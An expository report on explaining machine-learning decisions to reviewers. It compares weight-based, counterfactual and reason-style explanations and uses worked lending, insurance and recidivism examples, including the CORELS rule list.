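# Taking a Model Apart to Explain Its Decisions: What Weights, Neurons and Decision Trees Can and Cannot Justify

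## What it means to explain a decision by a model's parts

A decompositional explanation accounts for a machine-learning model's output by the model's internal parts, such as its weights, its neurons or the branches of its decision trees. Engineers use these explanations to find faults and improve a system. The explanations also matter to anyone who has to judge whether a decision about an individual was right, because lenders, welfare offices and parole boards use models when making such decisions. This reviewer may be a judge, an appeal officer, an auditor or the person the decision concerns (the decision subject). Reviewers need to know, for example, whether an applicant should have had a loan, and they rarely need to repair the model. It is an open question how far a description of the model's parts helps them judge the decision.

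### Models and their parts

A model is a mathematical function that turns facts about a case (its inputs, or features) into an output such as a score or a category. In the expert systems of the 1980s, programmers hand-wrote the rules connecting inputs to outputs. Machine learning replaces these rules with a training procedure that uses past cases with known outcomes, such as records of whether former borrowers repaid their loans.

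A model's weights are the adjustable numbers in its function. A linear model multiplies each input by its own weight and adds the results. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) describes training, for many standard models, as a search for the weights that minimise an objective over the training data. Roughly, these are the weights that bring the model's outputs closest to the recorded outcomes. The trained model is the function with the weights it has when the search stops.

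A neural network is a large formula made of many small ones. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results, applies a simple non-linear function to the sum (such as one that turns negative numbers into zero), and passes the result to neurons in the next layer. A decision tree is a sequence of tests, such as "more than one missed payment?", with a branch for each answer and a decision at the end of every path. Training selects the tests and their cut-off values. A random forest combines the outputs of many trees.

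### Opening the model and questioning it from outside

*Slave to the Algorithm?* (Edwards and Veale, 2017), an article on the European right to an explanation, contrasts decompositional explanations with what it calls pedagogical ones. A decompositional explanation uses the structures inside a model to explain the patterns they encode, which requires access to most of the model. A pedagogical explanation, which computer scientists also call model-agnostic, describes how the model's outputs respond to queries, without examining its internals. It requires far less disclosure from the model's owner, who may regard the internals as a trade secret.

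A lender with a two-part formula shows the difference. Suppose that the lender computes

score = 2 × (income ÷ 10,000) − 3 × (missed payments)

and approves any application that scores 4 or more. An applicant has an income of 35,000 and two missed payments. The score is 7 − 6 = 1, and the lender refuses.

Someone who can read the formula can see that income contributed +7 to the score and missed payments contributed −6. A set of numbers that splits an output among its inputs in this way is a feature attribution. Even without reading the formula, a person can submit altered applications and see the results. The score rises to 4 and the lender approves if the applicant has one missed payment instead of two, or still has two but has an income of 50,000. Each of these results is a counterfactual explanation, which states how the input would have had to differ for the decision to change.

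In a model this small the two routes nearly meet. A patient outsider who sees only approvals and refusals could work out that one missed payment weighs as much as 15,000 of income, though not that the lender writes the weights as 2 and 3 rather than 4 and 6 with a threshold of 8. For larger models the counterfactual itself takes some finding. Wachter and colleagues find it by turning training around. Training holds the past cases fixed and varies the weights; their search holds the weights *w* fixed and varies the input. Starting from the applicant's data *x* and a desired output *y′*, it looks for an altered input *x′* that makes

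λ(f_w(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

as small as possible. The squared term is a penalty for missing the desired output, and *d* is a penalty for straying from the real applicant. The factor λ rises until the output comes close enough to *y′*.

Which change counts as nearest depends on how the explainer measures distance. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each feature by that feature's typical spread in the data (its median absolute deviation) and adding up the results. If incomes typically vary by 10,000 and missed payments by one, removing a missed payment is a distance of 1 and adding 15,000 of income is a distance of 1.5, so removing the missed payment is the nearer change. If incomes vary by 30,000, adding the same income is a distance of only 0.5 and becomes the nearer change, even though the lender's formula is the same.

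Wachter and colleagues tried the method on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. With plain squared distance, the search proposed students whose race was 0.3 or −1.0, although the data contained only 0 for white and 1 for black. When the researchers restricted race to those two values, the counterfactuals for the black students in their printed examples changed the student's race to white. This shows a reviewer that the network's prediction depended on race. However, the researchers point out that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is no evidence that race played no part, because it describes only some of the facts on which the decision depended.

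Their title describes explanations that leave the black box closed, which is accurate for the person who receives one. Computing one by their method usually requires the model, because the search uses an optimiser that follows the function's slope. Such an explanation is still "pedagogical", because the term refers to its content, which concerns only inputs and outputs.

Edwards and Veale separately distinguish explanations by their focus. A model-centred explanation gives everyone the same information about the system, such as its purpose, its training data, its error rates, the tests its makers ran, and a simplified picture of its general logic. A subject-centred explanation starts from one person's record. It may show which changes would have altered the result, which training cases most resemble that person's, who else received similar treatment, or how often the system errs with similar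 people. Either kind can be decompositional or pedagogical. Among the decompositional explanations, the printed weights 2 and −3 are model-centred, and the attribution (+7, −6) is subject-centred. Among the pedagogical ones, a simple rule that an outsider fits to the system's answers on ten thousand invented applications is model-centred, and the applicant's two counterfactuals are subject-centred.

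Subject-centred explanations seem to suit somebody contesting a single decision, and Edwards and Veale think they are the more promising kind. They also describe a case where these explanations fall short. A refused applicant is in an unusual region of the model where raising or lowering either of two variables would bring approval. All the counterfactuals are true, but the applicant will still wonder why the model has such a region, which is a question about the model.

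An explanation may also lack fidelity, meaning that it does not closely match what the model computes. Simplifying a model to explain it leaves out how it handles unusual cases. Edwards and Veale suspect that people with unusual records are also the most likely to get a result that seems wrong to them and to ask about it, so explanations may be least faithful for the people who want them most. In 2017 they knew of no research on this and called for some.

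### Why a missed payment costs 3

A reviewer who has the lender's complete formula can reproduce any decision and has no fidelity problem. But neither the attribution nor the counterfactuals explain why a missed payment should subtract 3 points rather than 1 or 10.

Builders of expert systems ran into this difficulty decades ago. Edwards and Veale recount that by the late 1980s, researchers knew that a bare trace of the steps from input to output was not "meaningful" to people, especially non-experts. Wick and Thompson (1992), in *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, attributed the trouble to explanations that were "little more than a trace" of the problem-solving, which suited the engineers who maintained a system better than the people who used it. They argued that a good explanation often has to reorganise the line of reasoning and add information to support the result. An old example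 cited by Wachter and colleagues shows why the added information matters. A program recommends a tax cut because its preconditions, high inflation and a trade deficit, are both present. The program's designers had chosen those preconditions beforehand, and the explanation did not include their reasons.

One could ask the designers of an expert system why they chose a weight, but in a trained model nobody may have chosen the 3. It is there because it fitted the past loans better than other values did. That explains where the 3 came from, but it supports the refusal only if the past loans resemble this one and the other inputs were well chosen. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, warns that the weights of a linear model can be fragile in this way. In his example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model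 also has inputs for old age, infancy and weak immunity. If the lender added an input for recent job loss, the weight on missed payments might likewise change, even though no borrower had become more or less reliable.

A reviewer of the refusal can ask how the model produced it, what would have changed it, and whether it was justified. The model added 7 and −6 and compared the total with 4. One fewer missed payment, or 15,000 more in income, would have changed the result. Whether the refusal was justified depends on matters outside the formula: whether missed payments predict default among people like this applicant, whether the law allows the lender to use them, whether 4 is a sensible threshold, and whether the two missed payments happened. The first two answers still help with this last question. For example, an applicant who never missed a payment can dispute the 6-point deduction after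 learning of it.

Writers often distinguish explaining a decision from justifying it, but they define the two differently. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017), following Biran and Cotton, says that a justification tells people why a decision is good and need not describe the process that produced it. Similarly, in *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018), an explanation describes how the system arrived at a prediction, and a justification gives reasons to believe the prediction is correct. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023), in its account of legal reason-giving, treats a justification as an explanation plus an argument that the decision is right and just.

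If a justification need not describe how the decision was made, a lender can defend refusing a loan with repayment statistics that had no influence on the score. The reviewer then knows that good grounds for refusal exist, but not whether the lender acted on them, and could miss an unlawful ground.

In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, Górski (2026) argues most forcefully for justification, also using credit scoring as his example. He borrows philosophers' distinction between the context of discovery (how someone reached a conclusion) and the context of justification (what supports it). He observes that nobody expects a judge to hand over a record of which neurons fired during deliberation, yet technical explanations often offer the equivalent. Even source code, weights and training data together would not give a refused consumer anything to act on. For Górski, a proper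 justification sets out the facts of the case and the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and links them by an argument. His case is persuasive for consumers but weaker for auditors, since checking the weights may be the quickest way to find a forbidden input. Górski also accepts that engineers use technical explanations to look for bugs and biases.

In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, the philosopher John Zerilli (2022) asks for less than Górski, who wants the standards written into the explanation. Zerilli calls an explanation justifying if it enables someone who already knows the standards of the field, such as prudent lending or fair sentencing, to assess whether a decision was justified. Such an explanation does not by itself show that the decision was good. To guard against explanations that are merely convenient, he also requires them to be short enough to understand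 and to let people predict the system's outputs reliably. He thinks that reasons of the kind people give for their own actions can often meet both conditions. By his definition, "income +7, missed payments −6" may well be a justifying explanation for a loan officer who knows what missed payments usually mean, but not for an applicant who lacks that knowledge.

### Grades of access

Zerilli sorts systems into three grades by how much of them a person can follow. A system is fathomable if a person can take it all in at once and step through every calculation in reasonable time. Simple linear regression is fathomable, and so is the lending formula. Even the best possible access to a model therefore leaves the question about the 3 points open. A system is intelligible if a trained person can inspect it part by part, though not all together; a random forest is one of his examples. A system is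 merely tractable if its operations can all be computed exactly but do not resolve into steps that a person can make sense of. He puts convolutional networks, which engineers commonly use to classify images, in this grade, along with human beings. A fathomable system is also intelligible, and every technical system is at least tractable.

Much of this scheme goes back to Lipton, as Zerilli acknowledges. "Fathomable" is Zerilli's term for what Lipton called simulatable. Lipton's decomposability, the property that every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation, is close to intelligibility but stricter, because a model with anonymous or heavily processed inputs fails it even if its arithmetic is simple. Lipton's remaining notion, algorithmic transparency, differs from tractability because it concerns the training procedure, for instance whether one can prove that training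 will settle on a unique solution, rather than the finished model.

Zerilli links the grades to linearity and to the number of inputs, though he also counts random forests as intelligible, and they are not linear. Lipton is more cautious about judging a model by its family. He argues that neither linear models nor decision trees are inherently interpretable, and that a linear model with very many inputs, or a very deep tree, can be less transparent than a compact neural network. For this reason, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which still sorts models by Lipton's categories, caps the depth of its standard decision trees.

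For a reviewer judging one decision, though, the size of the whole model can be the wrong measure. Lipton notes that the number of nodes in a tree may grow much faster than the length of the path any single case takes. A tree twenty yes-or-no questions deep can have more than a million leaves, too many for anyone to survey, but the refused applicant's path has only twenty answers, which fit on a page.

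## The proposal to explain automated decisions as people explain their actions

A path of twenty answers through a decision tree may fit on a page, but a loan officer explaining a refusal would mention only two or three considerations, such as the missed payments and the size of the loan. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that an explanation meant to justify an automated decision should take the same form as the officer's. They were responding to policy proposals that treated disclosing a model's internals as the ideal. In 2018, for example, a committee of the British House of Lords called full technical transparency imperative in some safety-critical fields, and wanted regulators to be able to demand more transparent systems there even if those systems were less accurate.

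### The argument from practical reason

The argument has three premises:

- Justifying a decision belongs to practical reason, which concerns what to do, and not to theoretical reason, which concerns what to believe.
- When people justify what they did, they cite beliefs, desires and the factors they weighed, and never the states of their brains.
- Lenders, courts and police forces use decision tools to replace or support practical reasoning.

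Zerilli and colleagues conclude that automated decisions should be justified in the same form as human ones, so explanations that resemble human reasons are preferable to explanations of a tool's architecture.

Zerilli and colleagues argue that the second premise holds for public office as well as private life, because official decisions differ from private ones in content but not in form. A person may decline to move to Auckland because they dislike it, and an official may not decide on such a ground, but both start from beliefs and desires. Even a judge bound by precedent and rules of evidence has to address litigants as parents, shareholders or consumers, and so has to give reasons they can follow. People who have deliberated for months about a career or a house usually explain the choice in a few sentences, naming the decisive factor and saying why it mattered.

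The third premise is less secure. Zerilli and colleagues expect such tools to answer, among other questions, how likely a prisoner is to reoffend. The answer is a belief about the future, so by their own distinction its justification belongs to theoretical reason. The action is the parole board's decision to keep the prisoner in prison. The board can say that it believes the risk is high and wants to protect the public, but whether it should believe the risk is high depends on the evidence behind the score, including how often the tool errs with similar prisoners. Human reasons can include such evidence, as when a doctor cites a clinical trial, so the conclusion may still hold. But a reviewer then needs more than a list of weighed factors.

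The paper also compares human and automated decision-makers. Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* restates this comparison as two premises, that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers and that, if so, it is a mistake to demand more transparency from it. Günther and Kasirzadeh's *Algorithmic and human decision making* defends a higher standard for algorithms in some situations. The argument from practical reason does not depend on who is right, because it concerns which kind of explanation is suited to justifying a decision.

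### Dennett's three stances

Zerilli and colleagues make their idea of a human-style explanation more precise by using the philosopher Daniel Dennett's three ways of explaining and predicting what something does. The physical stance uses physics and chemistry, with facts such as mass, velocity and the arrangement of molecules. In the design stance, we consider how the parts work together and ignore what they are made of. A child who operates a video recorder by knowing what each button is designed to do is taking the design stance. In the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent that acts on beliefs and desires, and ignore the mechanism as well.

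Their example is Mary, who stays at home on a Saturday night because she had an expensive week, is saving to buy a home, and does not want to break her budget. These reasons explain her evening well without mentioning biology or engineering. An explanation from either of the other stances would have to list the states of billions of neurons, and neither Mary nor her friends would think of offering one.

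All three kinds of explanation apply to the lending formula from the previous section. The physical stance describes currents flowing through a server. The design stance describes a program that multiplies missed payments by −3, adds the result to the income term and compares the total with 4. The intentional stance describes a system that aims to avoid defaults and takes missed payments as a sign of default. Decompositional explanations belong to the design stance.

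Zerilli and colleagues take several features of intentional explanations from Miller's survey of research on how people explain things. These explanations are contrastive, because people ask why one thing happened instead of another. They are selective, because nobody expects every cause, and social, because one person gives them to another. A good explanation should also follow the philosopher Paul Grice's rules of conversation, which require speakers to say only what they believe, what is necessary and what is relevant. A printout of every weight in a network would break the rules on necessity and relevance.

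A selective explanation is useful to a reviewer only if whoever selects the factors does so honestly. An applicant reading a refusal letter can't ask about what was left out, as a listener in conversation can, so a lender that picks the two most presentable factors may appear to follow Grice's rules while omitting the one that mattered.

The proposal does not require machines to have minds. Zerilli and colleagues take no position on whether beliefs and desires are real even in people, and regard them as useful summaries of complicated underlying processes. They say the counterparts of beliefs and desires in computers will normally be elements of a high-level programming language. This concession is awkward because an applicant would rarely recognise a line of code as a reason.

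### What an insurer might tell a driver

The paper reproduces a practical example from *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018), an experimental study of how just people find automated decisions. In the example, a car insurer sets premiums using personal details and a sensor that records how the customer drives. A driver does not qualify for the cheapest tier, and the insurer could explain why in four styles.

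| Style | What the driver reads |
|---|---|
| Input influence | Age and driving experience greatly lowered the predicted chance of an accident (− − −), and keeping to the speed limit lowered it a little (−). Trips at night raised it (+ +), as did monthly mileage (+). |
| Demographic | Of female drivers, 29% qualified for the cheapest tier, as did 31% of drivers aged 30–39 and 26% of those who regularly travel at night. |
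| Case-based | A similar customer, Claire, was 38, had 18 years' experience, drove 850 miles a month and made a quarter of her trips at night. She had one accident in the following year. |
| Sensitivity | The driver would have qualified with 10% or less of her driving at night, or with 700 miles or less a month. |

In this report's terms, the input-influence style is a feature attribution and the sensitivity style is a pair of counterfactual explanations. Zerilli and colleagues think all four styles explain decisions at the intentional level, especially these two. They compare the input-influence style to a judge's reasons for finding a fact or passing a sentence.

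Suppose the driver is a nurse who works nights. She learns from the first style that night trips count against her, and from the last how far she would have to cut them. She can check whether the sensor counted them correctly and argue that an insurer should not charge people for working shifts. The demographic figures help her less. She cannot tell whether 26% is low without knowing the share of all drivers who qualified, and even a low figure would not show that night driving was the cause. Claire's accident is one event among thousands of past cases, and another customer just like her may have had none.

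None of the four explanations states a belief or a desire. A reader has to add that the insurer wants to limit its claims and believes that night driving leads to accidents. This is easy to add, but most of the explanation comes from the ordinary statistical content.

The example is also invented rather than taken from a working insurance model. Binns and colleagues created the cases to study people's reactions, and they say they were not concerned with how faithfully an explanation conveys a model's actual logic. The example shows what a readable explanation would look like, but it does not establish whether an insurer could produce a true one for a complicated model.

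### Two meanings of "weight"

According to Zerilli and colleagues, someone subject to a decision may want above all to know how the decision-maker weighed the factors. They therefore suggest that decision tools "divulge their weights", as judges often disclose how much each consideration counted. The word "weight" has two meanings here. The weight a judge gives to a defendant's remorse is its importance in that case, whereas a network's connection weights stay the same in every case.

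In a linear model the two are at least closely related. The lender's weight on missed payments is −3, so an applicant with two of them loses 6 points. A small network can already separate them. Suppose another lender's network has one neuron that subtracts an applicant's months of savings from the number of missed payments and turns any negative result into zero:

score = 7 − 3 × max(0, missed payments − months of savings)

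An applicant with two missed payments and no savings scores 7 − 6 = 1. An applicant with two missed payments and three months of savings scores 7, because the neuron's output is zero. The missed payments lower the first applicant's score by 6 points but don't affect the second's, even though every connection weight is the same for both. If the weights were published, neither applicant could see how much their missed payments counted until someone worked through the formula with their figures. Nobody could work this out just by reading the weights of a network with millions of connections.

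Zerilli and colleagues support their suggestion by citing a method that does measure importance case by case. In *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) aim to divide a network's output for one image among the image's pixels. The output for image *x* is *f(x)*, which might measure how strongly the network detects a building. Each pixel *p* receives a relevance score *R_p*. They want the scores to add up to *f(x)*, with no negative scores.

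To find the scores, one can start from a "root point" *x̃*, an image that resembles the real one but for which the output is zero, such as the same scene with the building blurred out. The relevance of a pixel is then

R_p = (slope of *f* with respect to pixel *p*, measured at *x̃*) × (x_p − x̃_p)

A pixel therefore scores highly if it changed a lot between the two images and the output is sensitive to it. For a large network a good root point is hard to find, and for a curved function the scores may not add up to the output. Montavon and colleagues replace this difficult calculation with an easy one for each neuron. Their method first divides the output among the neurons in the last hidden layer, then divides each neuron's share among the neurons that feed it, and continues until it reaches the pixels.

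The result is a map of the image that a layperson can read, with no connection weights in it. But the procedure goes through the network neuron by neuron and needs access to all of it. It is decompositional by the definition Zerilli and colleagues quote. Binns and colleagues also describe it as decomposing a system's "innards", and they left such methods out of their four styles because they wanted only methods that work on any model. Zerilli and colleagues welcome those model-agnostic methods too. Their preference for human-style reasons is best read as a preference about what the reviewer receives. It does not justify denying access to the model to the people who have to work out those reasons.

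"Divulge" also suggests that the importance of each factor is already recorded somewhere in the model. Montavon and colleagues point out that their two requirements do not determine this importance. One could spread the output evenly over all the pixels, or assign all of it to the first pixel, and still meet both. The relevances also depend on the choice of root point. For example, a detector with two pixels might output x₁ + x₂ − 2 whenever that is positive. For pixel values 4 and 2 the output is 4, and both slopes are 1. From the root point (2, 0) the pixels receive relevances of 2 and 2, but from (1, 1) they receive 3 and 1. Montavon and colleagues prefer a root close to the original image, and here (2, 0) is the nearest, but that is a rule for explaining the output, and the detector is the same whichever root is used. A judge who says that remorse weighed heavily is at least reporting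 a view of the case, whereas a pixel's relevance depends partly on a convention chosen by the person explaining the output.

### Short explanations that predict

Three years later, writing alone, Zerilli defended the proposal more carefully. He claims that an explanation that is structured like a reason and can track the system's behaviour is often enough to assess whether a decision was justified. His first argument, from parity, is that a machine in a human office, such as a seat on a parole board, should be held to the standards for that office unless there is some special reason against it. He adds that people and deep networks share the lowest of his grades of access.

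He then argues for the two conditions without relying on the comparison with people. Reason-like structure makes an explanation short. A council that bans tall buildings could explain its decision with scans of its members' brains at the crucial moments before the vote, or it could state that it wanted to protect recreational areas and believed the ban was necessary to do so. The statement is far more useful to anyone who wants to judge the ban.

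Zerilli argues that to judge whether an action was justified, one has to know why the agent did it, and so whether the stated factors really influenced the action. The sign of this is that someone who knew those factors could have predicted the outcome, and could predict outcomes for other inputs, including new ones. Prediction alone is not enough, because a perfect simulation of the system would predict everything it did without bringing the observer any closer to understanding why.

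Zerilli says the predictions should be clearly more accurate than chance and no less accurate than the explanations human decision-makers give. He admits that it may be impossible to measure how faithfully the reasons people give reflect their motives. If so, an auditor could not use human explanations as the standard and would have to set some other threshold.

Zerilli's main example is a network from a doctoral thesis that classifies offenders by their risk of reoffending. It has 80 inputs and hidden layers of 10, 40 and 4 neurons. He treats the facts about a prisoner as beliefs fed into the system, and the generalisations learned in training as built-in beliefs. One such generalisation might be that an offence above level 8 on a ten-point scale, by someone over 21, means high risk. Others might concern the number of previous episodes and good behaviour. Anyone who knew these generalisations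 could predict a low-risk result for a well-behaved 18-year-old first offender with a level 7 offence. If they instead linked high risk to Hispanic heritage and a sibling convicted over a union picket, they would be enough to challenge the legality of the score.

The example works because all the generalisations lead to the same risk rating. Had the 18-year-old behaved badly, the rule about seriousness and age would give low risk and the rule about behaviour would give high risk. The reviewer cannot tell from a list of beliefs which rule prevails, and in the network this depends on how the neurons combine their inputs. Zerilli calls his rules crude and says that extracting the real generalisations is the main challenge for the field. He also accepts that the system's "desires" are nearly trivial, since its only goal is to assign a score.

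Another of Zerilli's examples is a network that distinguished wolves from huskies. Researchers used LIME, which lists the features behind a single output without inspecting the model's internals, and found that the network relied on snow in the background. Zerilli restates this as a reason a person might give: snow indicates a wolf, this picture has snow, so it shows a wolf. Because snow in the background doesn't make an animal a wolf, a reviewer can reject the classification as unjustified without examining the network's weights.

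This case is persuasive, though it depends on the explanation being contrastive. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, shows maps of a husky photograph in which the highlighted evidence for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as that for "transverse flute". Such a map shows which parts of the image the network uses but not how it uses them. Highlighted snow would support Zerilli's conclusion only if snow made "wolf" more likely than "husky".

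Some explanations that do not use the language of agents, such as an account of how a regression reached its result, are also short and predictive, and Zerilli concedes that they may justify a decision equally well. This changes the original proposal considerably, because human reasons become only one way to meet his conditions. A reviewer then has no reason to reject a short account of a model's parts merely because people do not explain themselves that way.

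### The objection that unfaithful explanations mislead

Rudin opposes the practice that Zerilli defends. She defines an explanation of a black box as a second, simpler model that imitates it. She argues that the explanation cannot match the original perfectly, because then it could replace the original, so it must be wrong for some inputs. If it is wrong 10% of the time, a person who cannot tell when it is wrong cannot trust either model.

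A reviewer of a single decision can partly avoid this difficulty, because the outcome is known and the reviewer can check whether the simpler model gives the same one. Checking whether it does so for the same reason is much harder, and Rudin considers this the more important problem. Most models that predict reoffending use age and criminal history but not race. Because race is correlated with both in the data, a simpler model could reproduce the predictions fairly well with the rule that a person is high-risk because they are black. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made a mistake of this kind when it fitted a linear model that included race to the scores of COMPAS, a proprietary risk tool, and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race.

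Zerilli agrees that an explanation citing race would be "in some measure misleading" here. He thinks it misleads because it names a factor that the model excludes instead of the factors that determined the score. He does not object to its being simplified or imperfectly faithful, since a good explanation may be both. He thinks the explanation would still be valuable if it predicted the scores accurately, because it would reflect a real correlation between race and criminal history, which has social causes that include discrimination.

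Whether the race rule predicts accurately depends on the test. Suppose a model classifies everyone with three or more arrests as high-risk, and that 450 of 500 black prisoners and 50 of 500 white prisoners have that many. The race rule disagrees with the model on 50 people in each group, so it agrees in 900 cases out of 1,000, which matches Rudin's 90%. But if only the recorded race of a black prisoner with four arrests is changed, the race rule predicts that the result will change to low risk, while the model's result stays the same. Zerilli's definition of tracking covers inputs that are new to the system, so the race rule fails to meet it. Applied strictly, his second condition would exclude Rudin's example. He relaxes the condition only when he calls the explanation valuable anyway.

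The difference matters in an appeal. If the law forbids using race as an input, the race rule would lead a court to find a violation that did not occur. If the law forbids unjustified differences between groups, the court could use the same rule to identify a real disparity, though it would still have to learn that arrests produced it. Rudin suggests calling such rules summaries or trends of predictions instead of explanations, which would prevent the first error without losing the information. More broadly, she recommends using models simple enough to understand without a second model to explain them.

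### When the reasons are not enough

Zerilli accepts that reviewers sometimes need more than a system's reasons. The explanation may predict badly, or the system may have malfunctioned. When many features contribute equally to an outcome, a list of reasons must be long to predict well. A reviewer may also know which reason operated but not how to interpret it. He gives the example of a system that links asthma with recovery from pneumonia. Doctors treat asthmatic patients with pneumonia more aggressively, which improves their chances, so asthma itself is probably not protective.

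Zerilli introduces this as a case for a deeper, design-level explanation. But a fact about what hospitals do resolves the puzzle, and a reviewer could inspect every part of the model without finding that fact. Here, knowing the model's parts and knowing its reasons both get the reviewer only as far as the correlation.

Some philosophers have responded to these difficulties by proposing a second program, trained on the relevant subject and on moral philosophy, that writes an argument for why a recommendation is correct. The argument need not describe how the first program reached it. In their main example, a tool recommends palliative care for a man with late-stage cancer, partly because of his ethnic group. Knowing this would not help his doctor, and might lead her to reject good advice. The written argument would instead be that chemotherapy causes mouth ulcers and loss of appetite, and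 that this patient most values sharing food with his community. She can check each of these points herself.

The same philosophers also consider a bank whose program refuses a black applicant with a credit score of 680. The second program justifies the refusal by citing a sensible minimum of 720, but the bank refuses white applicants in the same position only below 660. Each letter is reasonable on its own. The proposed remedy is a regular audit that compares the stated grounds across many decisions. This may work for an auditor who has the files, but not for an applicant who has one letter. An audit of the letters could also miss the bias if the second program cited income in one case and length of employment in another, so that no two letters conflicted. Zerilli's condition that an explanation must predict is stricter. A minimum of 720 predicts that the bank will refuse a white applicant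 with 680, and one matching application would show that it does not.

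## A recidivism rule short enough to read in full

Some models are so short that a court could hand the whole model to the person it affects. Rudin prints one that predicts whether a defendant in Broward County, Florida, will be arrested within two years:

1. If the person is male and aged 18–20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21–23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
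3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

This is a rule list, in which the first rule that fits a person determines the prediction. All three rules here lead to the same prediction, so their order doesn't matter and meeting any one is enough. In Zerilli's terms this list is fathomable, while long rule lists are only intelligible. A reviewer can read the model itself rather than a simplified copy that might misrepresent it, so if any model's parts can justify its decisions, this one's should.

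### How the algorithm finds the rules

The list comes from an algorithm called CORELS, short for Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, ran it on 6,907 records from Broward County that ProPublica had published. Each record gives a person's age, sex and criminal history, and whether the person faced a new charge within two years. In total, 46% did.

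CORELS looks for the list that makes

(share of people misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

as small as possible. The penalty λ keeps the list short. In the main tests it was 0.005, so an extra rule had to correct about 31 of the 6,217 records used for training.

The algorithm builds its lists from about 122 conditions, each combining at most two facts, such as "male" and "aged 18–20". These conditions allow about 1.8 million lists of three rules and more than 200 million of four. CORELS avoids checking them all by discarding many at once. Suppose the best list so far has three rules and misclassifies 335 people in every 1,000, for a total of 0.335 + 0.015 = 0.350. Another list begins with two rules that already misclassify 345 people in every 1,000, for a total of 0.345 + 0.010 = 0.355. Later rules apply only to people the first two don't cover, so they cannot correct those 345 errors.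 CORELS can therefore discard every list that begins with those two rules. Once it has checked or discarded every list, it has proved that the best one it found is optimal. Rudin reports that the search took less than a minute on the Broward data.

"Optimal" here means only that no other list built from the same options does better on the same records with the same penalty. People chose those options and the penalty.

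### Accuracy beside COMPAS

COMPAS, the commercial tool that ProPublica investigated, uses more than 130 factors to score people from 1 to 10. To compare it with CORELS, Angelino and colleagues divided the records into ten parts and learned ten lists, each from nine of the parts, then tested each list on the part left out. On average, the lists predicted correctly for 66.5% of people and COMPAS for 66.0%, counting a score of 5 or more as a prediction of a new charge. The difference is much smaller than the variation from one test to another. Seven of the ten lists match the printed one except that their second rule covers ages 21–22 instead of 21–23.

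Neither tool is very accurate. Each is wrong about one person in three, while predicting "no new charge" for everybody would be right 54% of the time. But none of eight other algorithms, including random forests, did better by a statistically significant margin.

Results like these are central to Rudin's case for interpretable models. She argues that when data consist of meaningful facts, such as age and prior offences, complicated models are seldom noticeably more accurate than simple ones. While predicting faults in New York's electrical grid, she found that algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to read a model helped more than switching algorithms, because it exposed errors in the data that her team could then correct.

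A short model also needs fewer entries, which makes clerical mistakes less likely. If 1% of entries are wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries contain at least one error, compared with 3% of forms with three entries. Rudin suggests forbidding black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists.

Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, also prefer interpretable models to explanations of black boxes, but warn that interpretable models may be less accurate in medicine and elsewhere. Lower accuracy would limit how often Rudin's rule applied. For the Broward predictions, though, the simple model is as accurate as the black box, so the warning is no reason to keep the black box there.

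### Two people aged twenty

Suppose a judge consults the printed list when deciding whether to detain a man of 20 with no prior offences. He fits the first rule, so the list predicts arrest. A woman of 20 with no prior offences fails the first rule because of her sex, the second because of her age and the third because of her record, so the list predicts no arrest.

The man's lawyer can see that his sex made the difference and can challenge its use. An outsider could discover the same thing about a secret model by submitting both cases to it. The printed list also shows that no factor outside it affected the prediction. It has no rule about the seriousness of the present charge, so a judge knows to consider that separately. Rudin says that COMPAS leaves it out too, and suspects that many judges do not know this.

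Sex is the decisive factor only when the defendant is compared with the woman. When he is compared with a 21-year-old man who has no prior offences, age is decisive, and the prediction will change on his next birthday.

Both comparisons describe the model, not what would happen if a real person changed. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) point out that changing one feature in an explanation assumes the others can stay the same, whereas in life features often change together. The list supports the claim that a woman with this record would have received a different prediction, but not the claim that being male makes this man more likely to offend.

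### What the rules leave unexplained

The first rule's age cutoff of 20 comes partly from how the researchers grouped ages. ProPublica had sorted people into under 25, 25–45 and over 45. Angelino and colleagues replaced these groups with narrower ones for young people, beginning with 18–20. CORELS could not have produced the first rule with ProPublica's groups.

The prediction also reveals little about this particular man. CORELS gives each rule the prediction that is right for most of the people it covers, so the first rule implies that more than half of the men aged 18–20 in the data faced a new charge. That group includes men with several prior offences. No single rule could pick out men aged 18–20 with no prior offences, because that takes three facts and each rule could use only two. CORELS could have added an earlier rule exempting everyone of that age with no prior offences, but only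 if that rule corrected about 31 records. The list might predict arrest for this man even if most men with his record faced no new charge.

Even if 55% of men exactly like him did face a new charge, whether that justified detaining him would depend on how bad it is to detain someone who would have done nothing, compared with releasing someone who goes on to offend. CORELS counts the two errors equally. Angelino and colleagues warn that their models are not suitable for making policy, partly because the models leave out the consequences of right and wrong predictions and do not describe causes. There is also a legal and moral objection to detaining anyone because of what similar people did, and it would apply even if the percentage were higher.

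A reviewer could also miss a difference in errors between racial groups. Anyone can read the list and confirm that race is not an input, but finding that difference requires the records. When Angelino and colleagues allowed the lists to use race, none of the optimal ones did. Yet among people who faced no new charge, both CORELS and COMPAS wrongly predicted one much more often for black people than for white people. The researchers suggest this is because black people in the data tended to be younger and had longer criminal histories, with an average of 4.4 crimes compared with 2.6 for white people.

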